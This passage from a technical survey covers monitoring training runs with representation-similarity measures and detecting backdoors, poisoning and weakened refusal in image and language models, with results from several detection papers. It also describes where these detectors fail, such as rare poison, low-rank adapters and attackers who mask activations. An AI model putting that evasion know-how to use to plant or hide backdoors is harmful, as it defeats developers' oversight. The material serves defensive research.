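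Models' activations on held-out data can sometimes help identify unusual behaviour that the data does not test. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* compares 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence implies another. Their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on a set of tricky pairs, in which the sentences share words but the first does not imply the second. Differences between the models' activations on ordinary sentences alone had a rank correlation with these differences in accuracy of 0.46 when measured with CKA and 0.55 with Procrustes. In a harder test, with models that also differed in their pretraining seed, CKA had a correlation of only 0.12 with accuracy on sentences about numbers. The paper suggests that this may be partly because accuracy varied less.

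A model's activations on unrelated text can reveal what it has learned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained on narrow material such as false facts or risky financial advice. For each, the researchers averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 random texts. When they added a multiple of this average to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its training data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

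This is good evidence for recording activations on ordinary text, but weaker evidence for comparing examples with one another, because the trace is an average shift, which centering would remove. The trace also mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, so they suspect a form of overfitting. It is likely to be less clear when a developer fine-tunes on varied data.

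Comparing chosen groups of examples is the most direct way to test a suspicion, but the groups may differ in ways the developer didn't intend. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, word counts alone separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846. Activations from base models without refusal training reached 0.907 to 0.944, almost as high as the 0.946 to 0.976 of their safety-trained versions. Much of the separation must therefore come from topic and vocabulary, which fine-tuning has little reason to erase. A better contrast would pair each harmful request with a harmless one of similar length and wording. Cao and colleagues confirmed their main result on pairs matched for length.

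A developer can combine all three sources, but should then analyze each group separately, because ordinary examples would otherwise dominate the score.

### Telling harm from ordinary drift

Even if a harmful change appears in the matrix, the developer has to distinguish it from drift in a healthy run. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, measured this drift in image classifiers that learned 20 tasks in sequence, each with five new classes. After every task, they recorded the network's activations on the same held-out images from the first task. They trained ten networks with replay, which mixes stored images from earlier tasks into the training data. These networks stayed accurate on the first task, but their activations for its images drifted further with each new task.

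The similarities between images were more stable than the activations, but they also changed. In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.87 to 0.97, but between the first and last checkpoints it was only about 0.68 to 0.80. An alarm triggered when CKA with the first checkpoint fell below 0.85 would typically have gone off in these healthy networks. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one avoids these false alarms but could miss a harmful change spread over many checkpoints, so a monitor should record both comparisons.

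Si and Qin found the same combination of stable behaviour and changing activations in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one moment at a time. The networks learned 18 simple cognitive tasks using replay. Nearly all accuracies stayed at or above 95%, but the correlation between a trial's activations at the first and last checkpoints fell to 0.59.

Suppressing ordinary drift might make monitoring easier, but it can also impair a model's ability to learn new tasks. When Si and Qin penalized changes to the image classifiers' activations on the first task, drift decreased and accuracy on that task held up, but the networks learned new tasks less well. Penalizing changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks almost froze the activations and also impaired later learning. The researchers did not vary the task order, so the exact CKA values may not apply to other sequences.

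### Reference runs and thresholds

To know how much drift is normal, a developer needs harmless reference runs that otherwise match the run under examination as closely as possible, with the same starting model, learning rate, number of steps and amount of data. Nghiem and colleagues also kept the questions the same, training models on either dangerous or harmless answers to them. In two of their four models, the harmless training moved the average activation 72% and 65% as far along the seven trait directions as the dangerous training did. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether it is harmful.

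The results of Cao and colleagues support this. At the end of the chat template, activations moved a long way even in models that still refused harmful requests. The median movement was 0.84 times the original distance between the harmful and harmless averages. Fine-tuning also weakened the separation between long and short requests, to 72% of its original value in models that kept refusing and 58% in those that did not. The separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to 87% and 38%, respectively, and this loss stood out much more clearly than the general movement.

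One reference run is not enough, because the random seed also affects how the model behaves. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset with three seeds, and harmful compliance differed between seeds by up to 26 percentage points. In 4 of the 40 combinations trained with low-rank adapters, the model met their definition of weakened refusal with some seeds but not others. The same dataset may therefore be harmless in one run and harmful in another, so developers also have to test the model's behaviour after each reference run.

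The wrong baseline can also hide serious damage. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* describes an experiment that gradually removed directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which activations varied least. A change counted as detectable if it exceeded the difference between two networks trained from different random starting weights. CKA did not reach that level until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Fine-tuning runs start from the same weights and should normally differ less, so they provide a stricter and more suitable baseline.

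Thresholds may not carry over between models either. In the study by Cao and colleagues, versions of Qwen3-32B with weakened refusal kept 57% to 76% of the original separation at the end of the template, while versions of Gemma-3-12B that still refused kept 42% to 94%. So a value of 60% would suggest weakened refusal in Qwen but would be unremarkable in Gemma.

The choice of layer raises a similar problem. In Si and Qin's image classifiers, CKA in the first stage was only about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints, and it varied greatly from network to network. In the chat models, the readings for weakened and intact refusal began to diverge between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. A developer who does not know which layer matters might monitor all of them and react to the most extreme score, but this increases false alarms. *Revisiting the Platonic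 Representation Hypothesis* shows that the expected maximum of many chance scores can grow roughly with the square root of the logarithm of their number. For independent, normally distributed scores, the highest of 32 averages about 2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2.

The paper's solution is to repeat the whole search over layers many times on shuffled data and record the highest score each time. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure. But shuffling shows what scores unrelated networks would get, and two checkpoints of one run are always related. A developer monitoring training should instead use harmless reference runs and record the most extreme score in each run, over every layer and checkpoint.

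A strict threshold requires many reference runs. If the developer sets the threshold at the most extreme score from K harmless runs, a new harmless run from the same population has a 1 in K + 1 chance of crossing it. A false alarm rate of 5% per run therefore requires 19 reference runs, and a rate of 1% requires 99. That many runs is feasible for short fine-tuning but not for pretraining a large model.

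### How many alarms are genuine

The false positive rate matters more when harm is rare. Take 10,000 checkpoints, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor that misses 2% of harmful checkpoints and flags 2% of harmless ones:

| | Harmful checkpoints | Harmless checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 98 | 198 |
| No alarm | 2 | 9,702 |

Only a third of the 296 alarms are genuine. The error rates behind them are close to the best that Nghiem and colleagues report, 1.8% for missed harmful checkpoints and 2.0% for false alarms. In their test, however, 217 of the 468 checkpoints were harmful, so 213 of the 218 alarms were genuine.

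For 90% of alarms to be genuine in the example, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.11%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 2,700 independent harmless checkpoints with no false alarms. Nghiem and colleagues had 251 harmless checkpoints, many from the same runs, and give a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 4.4% for the false positive rate. That would mean 40 to 436 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless checkpoints in the example. More encouragingly, all five false alarms in their study came from runs that later became harmful. None came from the 12 runs that stayed harmless, although with so few runs the true rate per run could still be as high as 22%.

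Whether 198 false alarms are too many depends on what an alarm triggers. If each alarm stops an expensive training run, the developer will probably turn the monitor off. If an alarm only starts an automatic test of the model's behaviour, the developer tests 296 checkpoints instead of 10,000 and still catches 98 of the 100 harmful ones.

### What the weights already contain

The developer computes a similarity matrix from the weights and the probe inputs, so the fourth premise cannot mean that the matrix adds information to them. The loss kernel also needs desired outputs, training data and random noise, but the developer learns nothing more about the trained model from these. Anyone with the weights and the probe inputs could therefore, in principle, detect whatever the matrix reveals.

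The gradient kernel shows how close the two views can be. The kernel J Jᵀ has an entry for each pair of examples, while Jᵀ J has one for each pair of weights. Suppose u is an eigenvector of J Jᵀ with a nonzero eigenvalue λ:

J Jᵀ u = λu

Multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives

Jᵀ J (Jᵀu) = λ (Jᵀu)

So Jᵀu is an eigenvector of Jᵀ J with the same eigenvalue. It cannot be zero, because then J Jᵀu would be zero too. The same steps work in the other direction, so the two matrices have exactly the same nonzero eigenvalues. For two examples and three weights, take

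J = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1]]

Then J Jᵀ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], with eigenvalues 3 and 1, and Jᵀ J = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1], [1, 1, 2]], with eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0.

A monitor that uses only the kernel's eigenvalues, for instance to compute its effective rank, would get the same result from the table of weights, Jᵀ J. With squared error, Jᵀ J also approximates the curvature of the loss once the errors are small, so someone who already tracks that curvature would learn little more from the eigenvalues.

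The eigenvectors are more useful for monitoring because those of J Jᵀ contain a number for each example, while those of Jᵀ J contain a number for each weight. In an early version of the modular addition experiment, Lin found that the sharp drop after the second block of eigenvalues appeared around epoch 90, when test accuracy jumped. The drop would have given no advance warning, unlike the gradual change in the eigenvectors.

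A similarity matrix can present information about the model in a more usable form. A table for 750 examples has 562,500 entries, each about a pair of inputs that a person can look at. For a model with 100 million weights, JᵀJ would have 10 quadrillion entries, each about a pair of weights with no obvious meaning. For the image that moved from one class to the other, a developer can read the change directly from that image's row. The weights also determine this change, but a simple detector, such as a threshold or a weighted sum of the weights, cannot run the network to find it. This matters most when the developer has only a few dozen reference runs for building a detector.

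The similarity matrix also remains meaningful when the network changes how it represents information internally. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a harmfulness detector fitted to one layer of the language model Mistral before training had an AUROC of 0.30 after 400 updates, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Newly fitted detectors reached 0.83 to 0.87, so the information was still there. A similarity matrix compares examples within the same checkpoint and does not depend on an old detector, although thresholds based on it can still go out of date.

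### The case for weights and for loss

The best argument for monitoring weights is that it can work without any data, as Zhong and Raghunathan's method does. Even if no probe set includes the trigger, the change in the weights must still contain whatever produces the backdoor.

Other weight-based methods do need examples, and they resemble the gradient kernel. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) scores a fine-tuning update by how much of it lies in the weight directions that most affect the model's safe behaviour. With full fine-tuning, the score distinguished dangerous tasks from safe ones, and a developer can compute it before seeing any failures. The paper finds these directions with Fisher information, which averages products of gradients over examples and is the same kind of table as Jᵀ J.

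Nghiem and colleagues also fitted detectors to several simpler signals from their runs. The table gives the best version of each:

| Signal | Missed harmful checkpoints | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Size of the weight change, as one number | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |
| Size of the weight change, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Size of the change in average activation | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |

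Training loss did poorly, as expected from the fourth premise. The weights did just as poorly when the detector received a single number summarizing them, but much better when it received one number per layer. Comparing a detailed similarity matrix with the single-number summary would therefore be unfair. None of the signals in this table compares examples with one another, so the results don't show whether a relational signal would have done better than the weights.

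Monitoring the average loss takes almost no extra computation, and developers should do it even if it misses most rare harms. Separate losses on the probe examples are a stronger alternative than the average. They require only one pass through the network per example and directly measure whether the model gives the desired answer. If the probe set contains a prompt with a backdoor's trigger, the model's answer may expose the backdoor without a similarity matrix.

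Similarities between examples are most valuable when the developer cannot specify the right answer to an example, or when the internal change comes before the change in behaviour. Cao and colleagues found some evidence that the internal change can come first. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, the separation at the end of the template had fallen to a median of 50% after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final 45%, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 percentage points. However, a test with enough harmful requests would also have detected the problem at that checkpoint.

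## Detecting backdoors

Since 2018, researchers have compared a network's internal representations of training examples to find the examples that plant a backdoor. Most of this work filters a dataset that the developer already has, so the poisoned examples are certain to be among those compared. A monitor's probe set, however, may not contain any.

### Why poisoned examples form a cluster

Suppose an attacker adds photographs labelled "speed limit" to the training set of a traffic-sign classifier, but the photographs show stop signs with a sticker on them. The network still has to recognize stop signs, because the clean photographs keep their correct label. Apart from the sticker, the poisoned photographs look like any other photographs of stop signs, so they activate the same features. To give them the wrong label, the network only has to learn to give the sticker more weight than those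 features.

In an invented example, a layer has three neurons, which respond to speed limit signs, stop signs and stickers. A speed limit sign has activations (1, 0, 0), a stop sign (0, 1, 0) and a stop sign with a sticker (0, 1, 2). The score for "speed limit" is the sum of the first and third numbers, and the score for "stop" is the second number. The classifier then gives each photograph the label it has in the training data. The similarities, as dot products, are:

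| | Speed limit | Stop sign | Stop sign with sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop sign | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop sign with sticker | 0 | 1 | 5 |

A developer who looked only at photographs labelled "speed limit" would find two groups. Genuine speed limit signs have a similarity of 1 with each other, stickered stop signs have a similarity of 5 with each other, and the similarity between the groups is 0. The second group would not exist if training had moved the stickered photographs exactly onto the speed limit signs, as it did with the image that changed sides in an earlier example. Training doesn't need to move them that far, because the classifier only has to get the final scores in the right order.

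### Activation Clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, built a filter on this idea. They trained a network on the suspect data, recorded the last hidden layer's activations for every training example, and separated the examples by label. For each label, they reduced each example's activations to ten numbers and used k-means clustering to split the examples into two groups.

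They report F1 scores, which combine recall, the share of poisoned examples that a filter finds, and precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the method's F1 was 99.96%. Clustering the raw pixels gave 15.8%, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. The method also found every poisoned example among traffic signs and film reviews.

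Chen and colleagues tested whether a class with natural subgroups would split into those subgroups rather than into poisoned and clean images. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The clusters still separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy, and the poisoned images lay close to genuine 4s, 5s and 6s. They attribute this to training, which required the network to tell 7s and 8s from 4s but not from each other.

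K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Cluster sizes help when clean classes split about evenly and poison is scarce. But one clean class of digits split 30 to 70, and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29 to 71. A score for how distinct the two clusters are was 0.09 for the warning signs both with and without poison. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and see how the new network labelled that cluster. For the warning signs, it assigned 99% of the excluded images to their original classes. This test requires a second training run, so it suits an investigation better than routine monitoring.

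### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each example instead of forming clusters. For each label, they subtract the average activation and find the direction v along which the remaining activations vary most. Example i gets the score

τᵢ = ((Rᵢ − R̄) · v)²

where Rᵢ is its activation vector and R̄ is the average for the label. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains.

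The similarity matrix alone is enough to compute this score. Let M be the matrix whose rows are the centered activations, and let u be the top eigenvector of the Gram matrix MMᵀ, with eigenvalue λ. Then Mv equals √λ u, up to sign, so τᵢ = λuᵢ². An example scores highly if its entry in u, the main pattern of similarities within its class, is large in magnitude.

The method works only if the poison creates that main pattern. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the averages of the poisoned and clean examples are a distance Δ apart, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. This has to outweigh the natural variation in the class, so rarer poison must lie further from the clean examples. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable if Δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance that either group has in any direction. This requires a gap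 of about 11σ for 5% poison and 24σ for 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they note that the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary.

"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. As few as 250 poisoned images in one class could plant a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of test images containing the trigger. Removing the highest-scoring images often eliminated every poisoned one, and after retraining the trigger had almost no effect. Neither the length of an image's activation vector nor its position along a random direction separated poisoned images from clean ones well enough to filter them.

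The developer has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that many from each class. With a limit of 250, it would remove 375 images even from a clean class, so the removals don't indicate a backdoor. An alarm would need another measure, such as the largest singular value of the centered activations, which rose from 1,194 to 1,613 when backdoored images of planes were added to the bird class. But without a clean version of the class for comparison, a developer would not know that 1,613 was high. Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of computer code, where every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

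### Gram matrices within one example

In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) compute a Gram matrix for each input, where each entry records how strongly two features in a layer occur together. Their detector, Beatrix, learns the normal range of these entries for each class from a small set of clean examples, then flags inputs whose entries fall far outside it. This is not a relational signal by the definitions used here, because each matrix compares features within one input rather than comparing examples.

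Beatrix was designed to detect backdoors whose trigger differs from one input to the next, so that poisoned examples share no common pattern. Its F1 score on these was 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. It checks inputs to a finished model and can classify them one at a time. Ma and colleagues contrast this with SCAn, a detector that models groups of activations and needs about 50 triggered images to become reliable.

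### Triggers and natural features

Even a distinct cluster may not be an attack. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto some of the cats in the ImageNet image collection and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The same dataset could have arisen without an attack if people often photographed cats in hats. ImageNet also contains triggers that nobody planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to an unrelated photograph can make a model predict "tennis ball".

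Every detector therefore relies on an assumption. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures assume that poisoned and clean examples are separate in the activations. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones, or that common natural features are enough for good accuracy. Attackers can break the first assumption by making the activations of poisoned examples resemble those of clean ones.

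Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a feature, such as its margin in favour of their label, when exactly k other examples with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If training on a sixth cat in a hat raised the average output on cats in hats from 0.2 to 0.5, the strength at k = 5 would be 0.3. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no basis for choosing the planted one over it. The researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of a dataset to estimate how strength changes with k for one simple backdoor. Their practical detector uses an approximation that takes less compute.

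A new cluster is a reason to inspect the examples in it, but it does not prove an attack. Relational methods are well suited to this inspection because they identify particular examples. Chen and colleagues averaged the images in one suspicious cluster labeled "speed limit" and got a recognizable stop sign with a note stuck to it.

### Filtering data for language models

Language models produce long texts instead of one label, so a filter can't sort the examples by class. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares several defences on question-answering data. One of them, CUBE, clusters the activations of a model that has already trained on the suspect data. The paper's own method, GraCeFul, clusters gradients and needs no training beforehand. For each example, it computes the loss gradient of the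 output layer, which turns activations into scores for the next token. A cosine transform, similar to the one used in image compression, reduces the gradient to its broad patterns, and further compression leaves 32 numbers. GraCeFul then divides the examples into two clusters by the cosine similarity of these 32-number lists and discards the smaller cluster.

In plots of one poisoned dataset, these gradients separated clean from poisoned examples more clearly than CUBE's activations did. The filter worked as well with gradients from the last attention layer as with those from the output layer. But when it used gradients from the first layer, the backdoor triggers still worked 60% to 99% of the time.

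*GradSentry* also uses gradients of the output layer but scores each one alone. A gradient for a layer is a matrix, and its singular values show how its size is spread over different directions. GradSentry takes the 16 largest singular values, divides each by their sum to get shares pⱼ, and computes

H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

H is 0 if the gradient lies entirely in one direction and 1 if it is spread equally over all 16. Poisoned examples tend to have higher values. According to the paper, this is because training on them has to link the trigger to the response while preserving the model's ordinary behaviour, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The threshold is the low point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores.

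In one test, the researchers poisoned 10% of the 3,401 training examples in WebQA, a set of questions from web searches. They used the BadNets attack, which here inserts rare character strings into the questions. The counts in this table follow from the published rates:

| Filter | What it uses | Poisoned examples found | Clean examples discarded | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | Activations, compared between examples | 340 of 340 | About 620 | 100% | 52.3% |
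| GraCeFul | Gradients, compared between examples | 301 of 340 | 0 | 88.5% | 93.9% |
| GradSentry | Each example's gradient alone | 340 of 340 | About 271 | 100% | 71.5% |

GraCeFul has the best F1 because it discarded no clean examples, but it left 39 poisoned ones in the data. GradSentry found all the poisoned examples but also discarded 9% of the clean ones. F1 weights a missed poisoned example and a wrongly discarded clean one equally, though one is usually worse than the other.

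In this test, neither missing poisoned examples nor removing clean ones did visible harm. Without a filter, the trigger worked 84.6% of the time. After any of the three filters, it never worked, and accuracy stayed within a percentage point of its unfiltered level. Missed examples could matter more in a larger dataset. The filter with 88.5% recall missed 39 examples here and would miss 390 in a dataset ten times the size with the same share of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share. In that case, GradSentry's high recall is worth the lost data, unless clean examples are scarce or expensive.

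The trade-off nearly disappeared on the other three datasets, where GradSentry's F1 was at least 97.4% and GraCeFul's at least 99.2%. But the attacks in both papers may be easier to detect than real ones, because they all made the model add the same misleading sentence to its answers, which probably makes the poisoned gradients unusually similar.

### When poison is rare or in the majority

Clustering has trouble when very few of the examples are poisoned or when most of them are. If 1% of WebQA were poisoned, there would be 34 poisoned examples among 3,367 clean ones. Dividing the data into two clusters would then tend to split the clean examples by topic or style, because those differences account for more of the variation than the poison does. If 60% were poisoned, the clusters might separate clean from poisoned examples perfectly, but GraCeFul would discard the smaller, clean cluster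 and train the model on the poisoned one.

*GradSentry* compared the three filters with 1% to 90% of the data poisoned. When more than half was poisoned, its own filter had an average F1 of 98.8%, while CUBE and GraCeFul fell to 50% or less. When 5% or less was poisoned, it averaged 82.4%, still well ahead of the other two. The filter's recall was 100% throughout, so the lower score came entirely from clean examples it discarded. If it discards a roughly constant share of the clean data, it discards more clean examples for each poisoned one as poison gets rarer.

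Datasets with no poison are the most common case in practice. On clean WebQA data, GraCeFul kept only 52.5% of the examples, while GradSentry kept 89.4%. On CoQA, a collection of conversational questions, CUBE kept 56.8% and GradSentry kept 99.9%. A filter that always finds a "poisoned" cluster can't be used to tell whether a dataset is poisoned, even if it removes poison well when there is some.

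Principal component analysis of a model's activations can fail to reveal a backdoor when few prompts contain the trigger. In a case study by Zhong and Raghunathan, it separated triggered prompts from the rest of the data when there were 313 of them but failed when there were 10. Their model refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The rest of the data consisted of 313 harmful requests without the trigger and a similar harmless request for each.

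Triggered prompts made up 33% of the data when there were 313 of them and 1.6% when there were 10. By the formula ε(1 − ε)Δ², the trigger's contribution to the variance was about 14 times smaller in the second case, although the model treated each triggered prompt exactly as before. Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations. When the share of examples containing the concept fell from half to 1%, the F1 score of principal component analysis fell from 0.695 to 0.038.

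### Detectors that read the weights

A detector based on the weights doesn't depend on how many triggered examples the developer has. Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses the 20 main directions of the weight change in each of two matrices per layer. While the model is in use, WeightWatch measures the cosine between each token's activations and each direction, and records the highest and lowest values on ordinary inputs. It flags any input with a value outside this range. In the case study above, a single direction from the fifth layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it.

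Across nine sets of backdoored models, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of the completions with a trigger the first time they appeared, and fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. The false positive rate falls as the method processes more ordinary inputs. After n − 1 of them, the next one has about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low in a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false positive is at most about 2t/n. For a model with 32 layers, t is 1,280, and this bound drops below 1% after 256,000 inputs. Actual rates can be much lower because the directions are not independent.

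WeightWatch finds directions in a model's weights and measures activations along them. It monitors the finished model in use and can't flag a backdoor until someone enters the trigger.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a trigger phrase made the code contact a different address from the one requested. A script summarized each model's weight change on one page, listing the tokens that the change affected most. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then tried to find the backdoors by reading each page along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

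GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the hidden change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. If 1% of the models under review had this backdoor, about 28% of the models it flagged would actually have it. It flagged 15 of 16 models when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but 11 of 16 when 4% were. It missed every backdoor that altered a single character of the address. A short script given the same page also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it flagged 26 of the clean ones.

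GPT-6 Astra found none of the 48 backdoors in models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters. The more informative half of the summary was empty because it describes a component that these adapters leave unchanged. The problem lies in the summary rather than in adapter weights in general, since WeightWatch worked on models fine-tuned with adapters.

Bulut also tried a simple comparison of outputs. The original and fine-tuned models each read six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and a script listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. Using this list, GPT-6 Astra correctly flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned backdoored models and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. It also flagged 1 of 160 clean models from the main test group and 1 of 48 clean adapters.

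None of the six tasks contained the trigger, so the backdoor had slightly changed the model's predictions on ordinary inputs too, though not enough to change its answers. This is encouraging for a monitor whose probe set has no triggered examples. But the tasks were also web requests, so they were close to what the backdoor affected, and poisoned examples were far more common than in the pretraining attacks of Souly and colleagues. The comparison also measures individual predictions, so it gives no evidence that comparing examples with one another would work as well.

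### Losses during training

A network can fit all the poisoned examples by learning one simple rule, which is to predict the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) found that, as a result, the loss on poisoned images falls much faster than on clean ones in the first few epochs. This happened with all nine attacks tested, and the loss on poisoned images fell even faster when more of the data was poisoned. A developer who records the loss for every training example can look for those that the model learns unusually early.

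The signal is temporary. After about 20 epochs, many clean examples also have a low loss, so a loss-based filter becomes inaccurate. Some clean examples are easy from the start, and some poisoned ones are hard. Fine-tuning a language model may also be too short to show the difference clearly. Wu and colleagues trained for three epochs, so recording the loss once per epoch would give only three values per example.

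A newer defence, DeCE, modifies the loss function to keep the model from learning the backdoor, without trying to identify poisoned examples. Wu and colleagues found that it usually failed. On WebQA with the BadNets attack, the trigger still worked 91.9% of the time, compared with 99.2% without a defence. In tests by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, correlations between losses were much better at recognizing triggered inputs.

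### Comparing copies of a model during training

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) compares representations during training. The method is for a client who pays cloud companies to train a model and fears that one of them will plant a backdoor. The client divides the run into short segments and sends some of them to several companies' servers, with the same starting weights and data. Honest servers should return similar models. The client computes the distance between every pair of returned models, finds the tightest cluster of distances, and tests whether each server's distances fit that cluster.

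One of the distances they tried is based on linear CKA between the final-layer activations of two returned models. It compares copies from different servers at the same step, not one model at successive checkpoints. The timing of the various detectors is as follows:

| Method | What it examines | When |
|---|---|---|
| GraCeFul, GradSentry | Training data | Before training |
| Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, CUBE | Training data | After training a model on it |
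| Bulut's weight summary and output comparison | A finished model | After training |
| Beatrix, WeightWatch | Inputs to a finished model | In use |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | The loss on each training example | During training |
| Replicated training | Copies of the model from several servers | During training |

Jia and colleagues ran 15 experiments with 16 servers each, half of them malicious. Using Zest, a distance that compares how models respond when parts of an input are hidden, they caught all 120 malicious servers and wrongly accused one of the 120 honest ones. With CKA, the honest servers' models also formed their own cluster, but the paper gives no comparable detection rate. Both methods still worked at low learning rates, where distances between the models' weights became unreliable. This is some of the most direct evidence that a representation-based signal can detect a backdoor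 during training when a simple weight-based one fails.

The method's statistical test needs about six honest servers for comparison, and a high learning rate can make even honest copies differ too much. The method also takes a lot of computation. The main image-recognition run had 45 segments, and replicating nine of them on 15 extra servers would take three times the computation of the original run. That would still leave an 80% chance of missing an attack confined to a single step.

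A monitor that follows a single training run has no other copies of the model to compare, and comparing each checkpoint with the previous one would mix the effects of a backdoor with those of ordinary learning. Replication would not help if the client's own dataset were poisoned, because every honest server would train the same backdoor into its copy, and the copies would match.

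## Detecting shortcut learning

Unlike most backdoors, shortcuts can arise without an attacker. Researchers often study them with Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the background is a known misleading feature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water or land backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images of each type.

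### The four groups in Waterbirds

| Group | Training images | Answer based on the background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Right |

A classifier that ignored the bird would get 95% of these images right. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, an image-recognition network, until it classified every training image correctly. Its average accuracy on new images was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, but its accuracy on the group it handled worst was 60.0%. A developer who checked only the final training loss and average test accuracy would have missed this problem.

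To find out which feature a model groups images by, the developer can sort the probe set by bird and then by background. Each block of the similarity matrix then compares two groups that share one feature, both or neither:

| | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird, land | Both | Bird | Background | Neither |
| Landbird, water | Bird | Both | Neither | Background |
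| Waterbird, land | Background | Neither | Both | Bird |
| Waterbird, water | Neither | Background | Bird | Both |

If the model groups images by bird, similarities are high in the "bird" blocks and low in the "background" blocks. If it groups them by background, the pattern reverses.

The CKA between two networks depends heavily on the mix of images in the probe set. On a probe set with the same proportions as the training data, a network that groups images only by type of bird and one that groups them only by background have a CKA of 0.75, although they have learned different features. A random sample of 750 training images would contain only about 9 waterbirds on land and 29 landbirds on water. If the probe set instead divides each type of bird equally between the two backgrounds, the CKA is 0. Sagawa and colleagues divided their validation and test images this way to measure accuracy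 on the rare groups reliably.

### Following both features through training

With a balanced probe set, the developer can compare every checkpoint with two reference tables, one for bird and one for background. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first has activation p for a waterbird and −p for a landbird, and the second has activation q for a water background and −q for a land background. The CKA with each reference table is then

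bird: p² / √(p⁴ + q⁴)  background: q² / √(p⁴ + q⁴)

An invented training run might look like this:

| Checkpoint | p | q | CKA with bird table | CKA with background table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 2 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Late | 3 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

The match with the background falls from 1.00 to 0.41 only because the bird feature has grown; q has not changed. Since this drop could look as if the model is forgetting the background, a monitor should also record the strength of each feature. For the background, this could be the distance between the average activations for the two backgrounds.

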